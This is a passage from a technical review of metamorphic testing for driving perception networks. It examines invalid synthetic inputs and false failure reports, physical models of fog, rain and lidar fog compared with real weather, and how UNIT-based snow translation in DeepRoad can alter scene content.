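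Tian and colleagues acknowledged that their rain and fog images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, for instance because of the sun's position or the size of the raindrops. If none of the fog images could occur on a road, the number of false reports would rise from 130 to 4,544, or 72 percent of the total. The true number is probably between the two, but the check cannot narrow it down. The same uncertainty applies to Zhang and colleagues' counts for machine-generated weather.

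### Invalid inputs and coverage scores

Four years later, Dola and colleagues measured how many invalid inputs three published test generators produce, counting an input as valid if it was in-distribution. DeepXplore looks for images on which several networks disagree, DLFuzz makes tiny changes that alter a network's answer, and DeepConcolic adapts a technique that solves for inputs that exercise chosen parts of a program. They ran each generator on eight digit-reading networks, four trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and four on house numbers. Their validator rejected 42 percent of the generated inputs on average and between 73 and 100 percent in the worst cases.

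The average combines very different rejection rates. DeepXplore can cover part of an image or black out small patches. On the handwriting networks, the validator rejected more than 90 percent of the partly covered images and fewer than 1 percent of those with blacked-out patches. It rejected every input that DeepConcolic generated.

The figures also depend on the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second validator, which rejected every DLFuzz image for the handwriting networks. The first had rejected 36 to 46 percent of those images for three of the networks and fewer than 1 percent for the fourth. Both validators accepted more than 99 percent of ordinary handwritten digits, so they disagreed almost entirely about altered ones. The 42 percent figure is good evidence that generators often produce inputs outside the training distribution, but it is not a precise rate.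 A person might also accept many of the rejected images.

Invalid inputs also distort the scores testers use to decide when they have tested enough. In ordinary software, testers measure coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run, and invalid inputs don't increase coverage of the main computation. For neural networks, a common counterpart is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Both valid and invalid images add to neuron coverage.

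Dola and colleagues give the example of LeNet-1, a digit reader with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding the first 100 invalid images raised the total to 42, or 0.808. A tester who saw only the higher score would think the tests had exercised more of what the network does with digits. Across all networks, generators and four coverage measures, invalid inputs matched or exceeded the coverage of valid ones 72 percent of the time.

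A search that rewards coverage can therefore move towards invalid images. When DeepTest searches for combinations of transformations, it keeps a new image, and reuses the transformations that made it, if the image increases neuron coverage. Dola and colleagues tried to prevent the move towards invalid images by changing DeepXplore's search goal to include their estimate of how probable an image is. For LeNet-1, the original search found one valid failing image from 200 starting images, and the modified search found 29.

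### Why invalid inputs pile up among the failures

Even a small share of invalid inputs can produce most of the reported failures, because networks tend to fail more often on strange images. An input is invalid here if a violation on it would not show a fault. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 follow-up inputs and 5 percent are invalid. If the network fails on 60 percent of the 50 invalid inputs and 2 percent of the 950 valid ones, it produces 30 false reports and 19 true ones. About 61 percent of the 49 reports are therefore false.

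In general, let i be the share of inputs that are invalid, a the failure rate on invalid inputs and b the failure rate on valid ones. The share of reports that are false is then

i·a / (i·a + (1 − i)·b).

With i = 0.05, a = 0.6 and b = 0.02, this is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.019) ≈ 0.61.

Improving the network raises the share of reports that are false. If developers fix most of the real faults and the failure rate on valid inputs drops from 2 to 0.5 percent, about 5 genuine reports remain alongside the 30 false ones, so 86 percent are false. At the original failure rates, a filter that removes nine in ten invalid inputs and keeps every valid one cuts the false reports to 3 out of 22, or 14 percent, although real filters also reject some valid inputs. If a generator produced 42 percent invalid inputs in this sense and the original failure rates still applied, 96 percent of the unfiltered reports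 would be false.

*DiffGAN* (2024) generates images to expose differences between two networks. To correct for invalid images, the researchers removed duplicates, labelled a random sample of the remaining images as valid or invalid, and multiplied the valid share by the number of images generated. For handwritten digits, the invalid images included equal blends of two digits and images that were completely white or dark. Anyone who uses this method to correct a count of failures has to draw the sample from the failures themselves. In the example above, a sample of all 1,000 inputs would be 95 percent valid and would suggest that about 47 of the 49 reports are genuine, when only 19 are.

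Searching for failures strengthens the effect because the search concentrates on the kinds of image where failures are common. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) measured a defect detection rate of 100 percent for Sinvad, the generator whose patchwork images had fooled two validators. The inputs that produced this rate included plain black images. A comparison based on the detection rate alone would have ranked Sinvad at the top.

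### Audits of failure counts

Some recent studies have checked their reported violations against human judgement. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to create metamorphic tests for driving systems, asked people whether each case showed a violation. The relations and the participants both reported a violation in 29.3 percent of cases, only the relations did in 14.8 percent, and only the participants did in 19 percent. Participants therefore judged about a third of the relations' reports (14.8 out of 44.1) to be false. The relations also missed about 39 percent of the violations that participants saw.

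Human judgement does not always settle whether a failure report is correct. In one case, a snowy scene violated the relation, but people saw nothing wrong. The paper attributes the disagreement to different driving habits and argues that a car should slow down in snow. On that view, the report was correct and people misjudged the expected output.

The problem also occurs with text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers examined 967 violations by hand and confirmed 62 percent as faulty behavior. The most common cause of the false reports was a problem with the transformed input. Questions with more than one right answer were another difficulty. Asked how David Bowie is related to "Space Oddity", a model can correctly answer "singer" or "author", so a relation that requires the same answer twice may report a failure.

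These shares are far above the 2 percent in DeepTest, but they concern different systems and questions, so they are not an estimate of what an outside audit of DeepTest would find.

A count of failures can also mislead when every report is genuine. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an analysis of DoppelTest, a tool that generates traffic scenarios, in which 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the tested car should drive. The same paper cites a finding that the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems in simulation, counts many failures that the tested car did not cause and misses certain kinds of accident.

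*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a stricter way of counting for simulators that generate video of a drive as it happens. It separates valid failures and valid safety-critical events from duplicates, invalid scenarios, artifacts and cases where the simulator did not produce what the tester requested. It also records a short reason for each decision so that others can inspect the classification. DeepTest's figures would be much easier to interpret with such a record for the fog images.

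### Whether failures on unrealistic images predict real ones

A failure on an unrealistic image may still reveal a real weakness. Crude synthetic fog and real fog both hide distant lane markings, so a network that fails to detect the lane in one may also fail in the other. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by checking whether networks that perform well under synthetic changes, often called corruptions, also perform well under natural ones.

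Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one network falls from 80 percent on the standard images to 75 on altered ones, and another falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the altered images, but it lost 14 points and the first only 5. They therefore defined effective robustness as

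ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracy of network f on the standard and the altered images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the altered images that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would reach. A network with ρ = 0 does exactly as well as its standard accuracy predicts.

Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a network, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur or changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none was consistently better. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions predict natural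 robustness much better than others.

These results count against using synthetic corruptions as a general measure of robustness. They are weaker evidence about weather, because ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of objects, not photographs taken in fog or snow. A driving engineer needs to know whether synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made that comparison. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same clear-weather photographs. They tested them on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity, and on photographs from similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlations between the networks' scores were:

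| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow result supports the objection. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people, yet networks rank almost the same on it as on real snow. An image can be informative without looking realistic. Realistic images may also be uninformative. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its rain and snow to match statistics of real photographs, but cautions that this does not show whether rankings carry over to natural weather.

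For fog, the objection is much weaker. Synthetic frost, which is just a picture of ice laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues also correlated raw scores, without Taori and colleagues' correction for general accuracy. A better network tends to score higher on both synthetic and real images, which could produce a high correlation even if synthetic snow revealed nothing specific about snow.

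The newest evidence has the same ambiguity. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available models that answer questions about videos, using both artificial bad weather and driving footage from real rain, snow, fog and night. The published accuracies give a correlation of about 0.87 between the models' overall synthetic and real scores, but individual comparisons can reverse. Google's Gemma 4 was 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points ahead of Cosmos-Reason2, a model of similar size, in each of the four synthetic conditions, and 5.2 to 7.4 points behind in each of the real ones. The real videos also had different scenes and questions, so the weather effects may not have caused the reversal.

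Training on the synthetic videos raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the real ones from 76.7 to 81.1 percent. Part of the gain may come from practice with this type of question, since all the training methods He and colleagues compared used degraded videos. Fitting the synthetic videos more closely could also lower accuracy on the real ones. At a high learning rate, training for two passes through the data instead of half a pass raised accuracy on synthetic videos from 85.7 to 87.4 percent but lowered it on real ones from 77.8 to 75.0 percent.

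All these studies compare whole networks, and a good correlation between average scores does not show that a particular failure would also happen in real weather. A developer can reasonably use synthetic snow to choose between two networks, or treat a cluster of failures on it as a reason to record real snow, but needs evidence about an individual image before counting a failure on that image as a fault.

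DeepTest's fog lacks such evidence. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on images with their artificial rain and fog, which reduced its error from 0.18 to 0.10 on artificially foggy images and from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered ones. This shows that a network can learn to handle their fog effect. They did not test the retrained network on photographs of real fog, so it is unknown whether it would drive better in those conditions.

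## Fog and rain: image overlays and physical models

Fog accounts for 70 percent of DeepTest's failure reports. Tian and colleagues made it by combining several Adobe Photoshop filters. For the method they cite two web tutorials, one on creating mist in landscape pictures and one on adding "dramatic rain" to a photo. Such tutorials aim to make an attractive picture rather than to reproduce what a camera records on a foggy road. Tian and colleagues published their settings for the simple transformations, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3, but gave none for fog or rain, so readers cannot tell how many meters of visibility the foggy images correspond to.

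Zhang and colleagues described DeepTest's fog as a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled "smoke", and its rain as a group of lines drawn over the picture. They pointed out that a camera usually gets wet in rain, which tends to blur the image, and that DeepTest's rain lacked this blur. The dimming is also wrong, at least for dark objects in daylight, because fog scatters daylight towards the camera and makes a distant black car look paler than it would in clear air.

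Researchers still use such overlays. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, notes that rain is pasted in without regard to the scene's geometry and lighting, which often leaves obvious streaks and shifted colors.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera's view. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard model of these two effects to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy version of a large collection of street photographs:

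I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x)).

Here x is a pixel, J(x) is its color in the clear photograph, and I(x) is its color in fog. The depth d(x) is the distance in meters from the camera to the object shown at x. The transmission t(x) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The atmospheric light A is the color of the fog, which the model holds constant across the image. The attenuation coefficient β, in units of 1 per meter, sets how thick the fog is.

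With β = 0.03, a visibility of about 100 meters, about 55 percent of the light from an object at 20 meters arrives (t = exp(−0.6)). At 80 meters, about 9 percent does (t = exp(−2.4)). A uniform overlay mixes the same share of gray into every pixel, so it fades both objects equally.

Suppose two dark cars have a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fog has a brightness of 0.8, and the overlay keeps 30 percent of the photograph everywhere. The difference in brightness between each car and the fog is then:

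| Distance of the car | Fog equation | Uniform overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 80 m | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The overlay makes the near car harder to see than real fog would and the far car much easier. With a thicker overlay, a detector could miss a near car that would be clearly visible in real fog, and the tester would report a false failure. The tester could also make the opposite mistake with the far car, passing a detector that might miss it in real fog.

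The equation also helps the tester decide which objects a system should still detect. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, fogged photographs at visibilities down to 50 meters and kept every object label from the clear originals. At 50 meters, β is about 0.06, so only 0.25 percent of the light from a car 100 meters away reaches the camera. If the clear car differs from the fog by 0.6, as above, the foggy one differs by 0.0015, which is less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file. No detector could find that car, and a relation that requires the same list of objects before and after the fog would report a failure. A tester who knows t for each object can remove such cars from the expected output, but DeepTest's filters don't provide t.

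### Distance, light and camera noise

The equation requires the distance to every pixel, which a photograph does not contain. Sakaridis and colleagues began with distances computed from two cameras mounted side by side, but these distances had large holes and many errors. They divided each image into about 2,000 patches of similar color and fitted a flat plane to each patch where at least 60 percent of the distances were usable. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar color. Finally, they smoothed the transmission values while preserving the edges visible in the photograph.

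Small errors in distance do little harm. At β = 0.03, placing a car at 24 meters instead of 20 lowers the transmission from 55 to 49 percent. Errors in the sky's distance are more serious. Mohamed and Huang tried a program that fills the gaps between laser measurements, but it placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 meters away, so the equation left the sky too clear while correctly fading the objects in front. They switched to a network that estimates distance from a single picture. Its typical error within 120 meters was about twice as large (3.9 meters against 1.9), but it placed the sky more than a kilometer away, where any fog hides everything. Mistakes around glass and fine detail still leave patches of misplaced fog.

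Programs usually estimate the fog's color, A, from the sky in the photograph. A blue sky then produces blue fog, although real fog droplets scatter all visible colors about equally. Mohamed and Huang found nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue in more than 2,000 real foggy photographs, so they forced A to be a neutral gray.

Sunlight is harder to correct because the equation only fades a sunny photograph's sharp shadows and strong contrast, whereas most of those shadows would not form in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected photographs with an overcast sky, and required that the estimate of A come from a pixel that shows sky. Only 550 of 3,475 images met both conditions. A tester who fogs a whole collection without such a selection may be testing mostly on unconvincing images.

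A single value of A also fails when the scene contains lamps. Headlights and street lamps brighten the fog around them, and a driver's own high beams light up the fog in front of the car. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by tracing light through a virtual 3D scene, including light that bounces off roads and buildings before it reaches the fog. It then passes the result through a model of the camera's lens, sensor and image processing.

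The sensor model matters because of noise. Xie and colleagues show that real photographs contain more visible noise in thicker fog, once an editor stretches the contrast to bring out hidden objects. The fog equation instead fades the noise in the clear photograph along with everything else. For the dark car at 80 meters, suppose a pixel of full brightness collects 10,000 electrons. A pixel's random variation is roughly the square root of its electron count. In the clear photograph, the car's pixels collect 2,000 electrons and vary by about 45, which the equation multiplies by 0.09, to about 4. In real fog, the same pixels have a brightness of about 0.75, so they collect 7,500 electrons and vary by about 86. The synthetic image therefore has about 20 times less noise, and a detector may find a faint car in it that noise would hide on the road.

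Xie and colleagues checked their simulation against artificial mist in a glass box 1.5 meters long. As the mist thinned, a phone photographed a color chart every second and a laser measured the mist's density. Unlike the colors from the standard equation, the simulated colors followed the real ones.

The equation's usual form also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere. *Into the Fog* (2024) asked 48 people to compare even and uneven fog. They judged uneven fog more realistic in videos, but even fog more realistic in still images. In a video, the fog patches also have to drift plausibly from frame to frame, which matters most for a network that compares frames, like Rambo.

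### Rain

Tremblay, Halder and colleagues developed a physical model of rain in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), which extends their *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019). They treat drops that cover at least one pixel differently from those that cover less than one.

Most drops are too far away for that. In rain of 50 millimeters an hour, only 1.24 percent of them cover a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

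t = exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d),

where R is the rainfall in millimeters per hour and d is the distance in kilometers. At 50 millimeters an hour, about 92 percent of the light arrives from 20 meters and 71 percent from 80 meters. Even heavy rain therefore hides distant objects far less than the fog in the example above.

Drops that cover at least a pixel appear as streaks because they move while the shutter is open. Tremblay and colleagues simulate the path of every drop wider than 1 millimeter, including its motion relative to the car. They use exposures of 2 and 5 milliseconds, during which a drop falling at 7 meters per second covers 1.4 and 3.5 centimeters, respectively. They take the shape of each streak from a library covering different drop sizes and the way drops wobble as they fall. Each drop acts as a lens with a 165-degree field of view, so it gathers light from much of the scene and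 the sky. Its streak shows up against a dark background but is hardly visible against a bright one. Lines of one color drawn across the whole picture do not vary in this way.

Drops on the lens or windshield look quite different, which a formula for focus makes clear. A point at distance d from a camera focused at distance p produces a blurred spot of diameter

c = f²·|d − p| / (N·d·(p − f)),

where f is the focal length and N is the f-number, which describes how wide the lens opening is. Tremblay and colleagues use this formula for falling drops, with p = 6 meters. With f = 6 millimeters and N = 2, a drop 2 meters away is blurred by 6 micrometers, or about one pixel on a typical sensor. A drop on a windshield 5 centimeters away is blurred by 0.36 millimeters, or about 70 pixels. It appears as a wide smear that distorts whatever lies behind it. Other researchers have modeled such drops by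 tracing light through their 3D shape, but Tremblay and colleagues' physical model leaves them out.

Their model also omits wet surfaces, reflections, clouds and spray from other vehicles. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 participants gave the physical rain an average of 0.44 for realism, compared with 0.77 for real photographs and 0.08 to 0.30 for three earlier methods. The program draws streaks without regard to the scene, so some appear in front of objects that should hide them. It is also slow, taking about two minutes per image on one processor core for rain of 100 millimeters an hour.

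Wet roads are difficult to simulate because their appearance depends on materials and light sources that a photograph does not identify. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a collection of drone images, uses a physical formula for fog but concludes that this approach cannot reproduce rain, so it uses a neural network instead. Synthetic rain without reflections cannot expose some detector faults. For example, on a wet road at dusk, a detector may mistake the reflection of a car's tail lights for a second car.

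### Fog in laser scans

A laser scanner measures distance by timing the echo of a light pulse, so fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. According to Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, the echo from an object at distance R has the strength

i_fog = i_clear·exp(−2αR),

where α plays the same role for the laser as β does for the camera. With α = 0.03 per meter, an echo from 20 meters keeps 30 percent of its strength and one from 80 meters keeps 0.8 percent.

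The droplets also produce their own echo. For each pulse, the simulation calculates both echoes and keeps the stronger one. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place and becomes fainter. Otherwise, the point moves to roughly the distance where the fog's echo peaks and looks like an obstacle there.

These ghost points mostly appear where the laser hits nothing solid nearby. In one of Hahner and colleagues' real recordings, the road has a hill on the left and open land on the right, and the ghost points appear only on the right. A tester who imitates fog by deleting points at random would not reproduce the ghost points or the pattern of where they appear.

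*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) added this kind of fog to a driving simulator. As the fog thickened, the object detector's range shrank, and in the thickest fog it reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car. A metamorphic relation should treat these errors differently, because a missed car at 80 meters may be beyond what the sensor can measure in fog, while reporting a nonexistent pedestrian is an error in any weather.

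The laser's echo depends on droplet size as well as visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated the echo from droplet sizes and found that the usual visibility-based approximation overstates detector performance in strong fog. For cars, accuracy fell by about 10 percent.

Tests of a system that combines sensors should apply the same fog to all of them. If a tester fogs the camera image and leaves the laser scan clear, the system receives a combination that no foggy road produces and can rely on the scan. Mohamed and Huang set the fog for both sensors with one visibility value. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) also fogs both, at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 meters. It uses Hahner and colleagues' method for the laser, and explains that it uses synthetic fog because real fog is difficult to label in 3D.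 *FogDrive* (2026) offers simulated camera and laser data at three fog densities, and warns users to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### Recording real weather

Testers can produce real fog on demand in a chamber. The French agency CEREMA operates one in Clermont-Ferrand that is 30 meters long, 5.5 meters wide and 2 meters high. It can hold visibility at a chosen level and produce either small or large droplets. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) moved targets of known reflectivity through the chamber, away from a car with its high beams on. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) compared laser scanners there on a fixed scene containing mannequins and reflector posts.

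A fog chamber allows a fair metamorphic comparison because only the fog changes between two recordings, but it is too short to show how fog affects images at long range. At β = 0.03, 41 percent of the light from an object at the far end of the chamber reaches the camera, compared with 9 percent from an object 80 meters away on the road.

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) photographed roads in real fog, rain, snow and darkness instead of simulating them. They drove the same Swiss routes in good and bad conditions and used GPS to match the pictures. The dataset has 4,006 labeled photographs, about 1,000 for each condition, and each has a counterpart taken in clear daylight.

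Annotators first labeled only what they could recognize with certainty in the bad-weather picture. They then labeled more with the help of the clear picture and the original video. The difference between the two rounds shows which regions they could not label with certainty from the bad-weather picture alone. A metamorphic tester needs this information to decide which parts of an expected output still apply. The pairs of clear and bad-weather pictures are less suitable as source and follow-up inputs, because the traffic and the exact camera position changed between drives.

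### Synthetic weather compared with real weather

In most comparisons, researchers train a network on synthetic weather and test it on real weather. The table gives scores in percent. Each study measures something slightly different, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Synthetic weather | Real test data | Trained on clear weather | Trained with synthetic weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes (Sakaridis and colleagues) | 101 photographs in fog | 34.9 | 37.8 |
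| Laser fog, PV-RCNN detector (Hahner and colleagues) | 786 scans in dense fog | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Laser fog, PointPillars detector (Hahner and colleagues) | The same 786 scans | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Physical rain (Tremblay and colleagues) | 609 photographs in rain | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Fog at one density (Mohamed and Huang) | 1,140 photographs in fog | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Fog at five densities (Mohamed and Huang) | The same 1,140 photographs | 6.5 | 5.9 |

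Better physics helped in two of these studies. For Foggy Cityscapes, filling the holes in the distance data by copying the nearest value gave a score of 36.2 on real fog, instead of 37.8. Hahner and colleagues' laser fog gave better results in real fog than an earlier simulation that aimed only to reproduce measurements from a 30-meter fog chamber. The improvement held for all five detectors they tried and ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

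However, the gains are small and depend on how the network is trained. With a different learning-rate schedule, training on Foggy Cityscapes lowered the score on real fog from 34.9 to 34.4.

The newest study, by Mohamed and Huang, found no gain from synthetic fog alone. They trained networks on up to 270,000 photographs, and the one that had never seen fog did slightly better in real fog than the two trained on synthetic fog. People preferred their fog to an older method's in 93 percent of 440 comparisons. But when they trained networks on each kind of fog and then on real fog, the older method's average score was 27.9 and theirs was at most 27.2, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. That experiment used the same distance estimates for both methods, so it mainly compared the color and brightness of the fog and does not show that accurate distances are unimportant.

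All of these networks did badly on the real foggy photographs, which came from a different camera and different places. The network trained on clear weather scored about 33.5 on clear photographs like those in its training data and 6.5 on the foggy ones. Mohamed and Huang did not test it on clear photographs from the second camera, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to fog.

The network trained on fog of one density scored 31.9 on synthetic fog but did no better in real fog than a network without that training. A tester who used only the synthetic images would have concluded that this network copes with fog.

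Tremblay and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison of the same kind of network's losses in synthetic and real rain. In real rain, their object detector's score fell by half, from 32.5 to 16.3. (One table in the paper gives 24.7 and 11.1, a similar proportional drop.) In synthetic rain of 200 millimeters an hour, an extreme cloudburst, it fell by only 41 percent, from 34.6 to 20.4. However, the real photographs show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, which the physical model doesn't produce, and no falling rain.

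The mismatch is reversed for a network that estimates distances, whose error rose by 19 percent in real rain but roughly tripled in synthetic rain of 200 millimeters an hour. Tremblay and colleagues found that the error grows about linearly with the rainfall, so a rise of 19 percent would correspond to roughly 20 millimeters an hour. No single setting of the synthetic rain reproduces both real effects, because matching the distance network's error takes about 20 millimeters an hour and matching the detector's takes more than 200. These figures are rough, since the real rain photographs came from only 15 drives through different scenes. They suggest that the streaks, the most carefully modeled part of the rain, are not what degrades detection most.

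Even a perfect fog model, applied to a photograph of a clear day, would still show ordinary traffic with its lights off. Mohamed and Huang note that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog. The drivers who are out switch on their lights, slow down and leave larger gaps. At 80 meters in the fog of the first example, a dark car without lights almost disappears, while a car with its rear fog lamp on may be easy to see. A detector that misses the unlit car fails the synthetic test but might do well on a real foggy road.

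Puddles cause a similar problem for steering. The synthetic rain adds no standing water, so the original steering angle is still correct for the picture. On a real road in the same rain, a careful driver might steer around a deep puddle, and a system that did the same would violate the relation.

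## Weather generated by neural networks

Snow is even harder to add with a formula than rain. It settles on some surfaces and not on others, hides lane markings and changes the light, and a photograph taken in clear weather contains little of the information a program would need to calculate these effects. A neural network can instead learn what snowy roads look like from photographs of them. Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to metamorphic testing in 2018 with DeepRoad. They argued that simple rules could not produce snowy scenes, because the road and the trees beside it need different changes.

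The ideal training data would show the same road, with the same traffic, in clear weather and in snow. Hardly any such pairs exist, so DeepRoad uses UNIT, a method designed for unpaired images and described in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017). The tester supplies one set of photographs taken in clear weather and another taken in snow, and the two sets don't have to show the same scenes.

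### How UNIT translates an image

UNIT consists of six networks that learn together:

- Two encoders, E₁ for clear images and E₂ for snowy ones, turn an image into a code, which is a grid of numbers that should describe the scene but not the weather.
- Two generators, G₁ and G₂, turn a code into a clear or a snowy image.
- Two discriminators, D₁ and D₂, estimate the probability that a clear or a snowy image is a real photograph rather than a translation.

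To add snow to a clear photograph x₁, the trained system encodes it with the clear-image encoder E₁ and generates a snowy image from the code with the snowy-image generator G₂, which gives G₂(E₁(x₁)). This works only if both encoders give the same scene the same code. To encourage that, the two encoders share their last layer and the two generators share their first layer.

Training reduces three kinds of error, or losses. UNIT also adds random noise to each code and keeps the codes within a standard range. Without those details, the losses for a clear image x₁ are:

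- The reconstruction loss, |x₁ − G₁(E₁(x₁))|, is the difference between the photograph and a copy drawn from its code in the same weather. A low value means that the code contains enough detail to redraw the scene.
- The adversarial loss is log D₂(x₂) + log(1 − D₂(G₂(E₁(x₁)))), where x₂ is a real snowy photograph. D₂ learns to raise this value, while E₁ and G₂ learn to lower it. If D₂ gives the real photograph a probability of 0.9 and the translation 0.2, the value is −0.33. If the translations become so good that D₂ can only answer 0.5 for both, it falls to −1.39.
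- The cycle-consistency loss, |x₁ − G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x₁))))|, is the difference between the photograph and the result of translating it to snow and back.

### Why a convincing image can show the wrong road

The adversarial loss rewards images that look like snowy photographs. D₂ never receives the original clear photograph, so a missing car or a road that bends the wrong way does not affect its estimate.

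The other two losses are meant to preserve the scene, but they do not guarantee it. Suppose each set contains one left bend and one right bend, and the networks settle on these codes:

| Code | Clear image | Snowy image |
|---|---|---|
| a | Left bend | Right bend |
| b | Right bend | Left bend |

Every reconstruction is perfect. The translations are identical to real snowy photographs, so D₂ can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The clear left bend becomes a snowy right bend, and translating it back restores the original, so the cycle loss is zero. Yet every translation reverses the correct steering angle. Liu, Breuel and Kautz acknowledge the general problem that infinitely many ways of matching two sets of images fit the sets equally well, so any method needs further assumptions.

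UNIT is unlikely to mirror a whole road, because its latent code keeps the layout of the image at a quarter of the original width and height, and leaving each part in place is the easiest solution to learn. Smaller changes, such as removing a car, are more plausible. If 60 percent of the clear photographs show a car ahead but only 20 percent of the snowy ones do, D₂ can learn to treat a car as a sign that an image is a translation, and G₂ can then lower the adversarial loss by removing cars. The cycle loss discourages this because the return translation has to restore the car, but a faint trace of the car in the snow may be enough to restore it. Zhang and colleagues concede that trees or cars may be missing from their images and that this may threaten the validity of the tests.

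Liu, Breuel and Kautz measured how well UNIT preserves content by using it to turn satellite photographs into street maps and comparing the results with the true maps. They counted a pixel as correct if its color was within 16 levels of the true color. The full method got 60.0 percent of pixels right. Removing the shared layers lowered this to 56.9 percent, and removing the cycle loss lowered it to 56.8 percent. These figures do not apply to snowy roads, for which there are no true pictures to compare against.

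Image translation seems especially likely to lose fine detail. When Liu, Breuel and Kautz translated computer-generated street scenes into realistic ones, buildings, roads and cars came out better than people. *Cross-Domain Medical Image Translation by Shared Latent Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020) reports that detailed structures in CT scans are lost by both UNIT and CycleGAN, a related method that has the cycle loss but no shared layers. In a road image, the lost detail could be a distant pedestrian or a traffic light, which matters more for testing object detection than for testing steering.

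### DeepRoad's data

Zhang and colleagues took their clear images from highway recordings published by Udacity, an online school that ran a competition for steering networks. The two drives they used for testing contain 20,826 images. They took 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube, and removed frames in which the wipers crossed the view. Liu, Breuel and Kautz had used 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy images for their street scenes.

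Each kind of weather came from a single video. According to the reference list in Zhang and colleagues' preprint, the snow is from a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7 a.m. in early January, and the rain is from an hour-long recording titled "Rain on a car roof". Zhang and colleagues looked for long videos to get varied images, but the images for each kind of weather still come from one camera and probably few roads.

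This matters because UNIT learns every consistent difference between the two sets, without separating the weather from the rest. Zhang and colleagues note with approval that one of their snowy images has a fairly dark sky and light in front of the car. UNIT may have learned both from a video filmed around sunrise. If a steering network fails on this image, the cause may be the darkness rather than the snow.

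*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) identifies two further limits of UNIT. UNIT performs well only if the two sets of images have similar patterns, which is doubtful for a sunny highway and a snowy town. It also learns only one style of output, so a tester cannot ask for lighter snow. Its successor, MUNIT, encodes the scene and the style separately, so it can draw the same road in several styles.

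### DeepRoad's failure counts

Zhang and colleagues tested three networks from the Udacity competition and counted the images whose translation changed the steering angle by more than a given bound:

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
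| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

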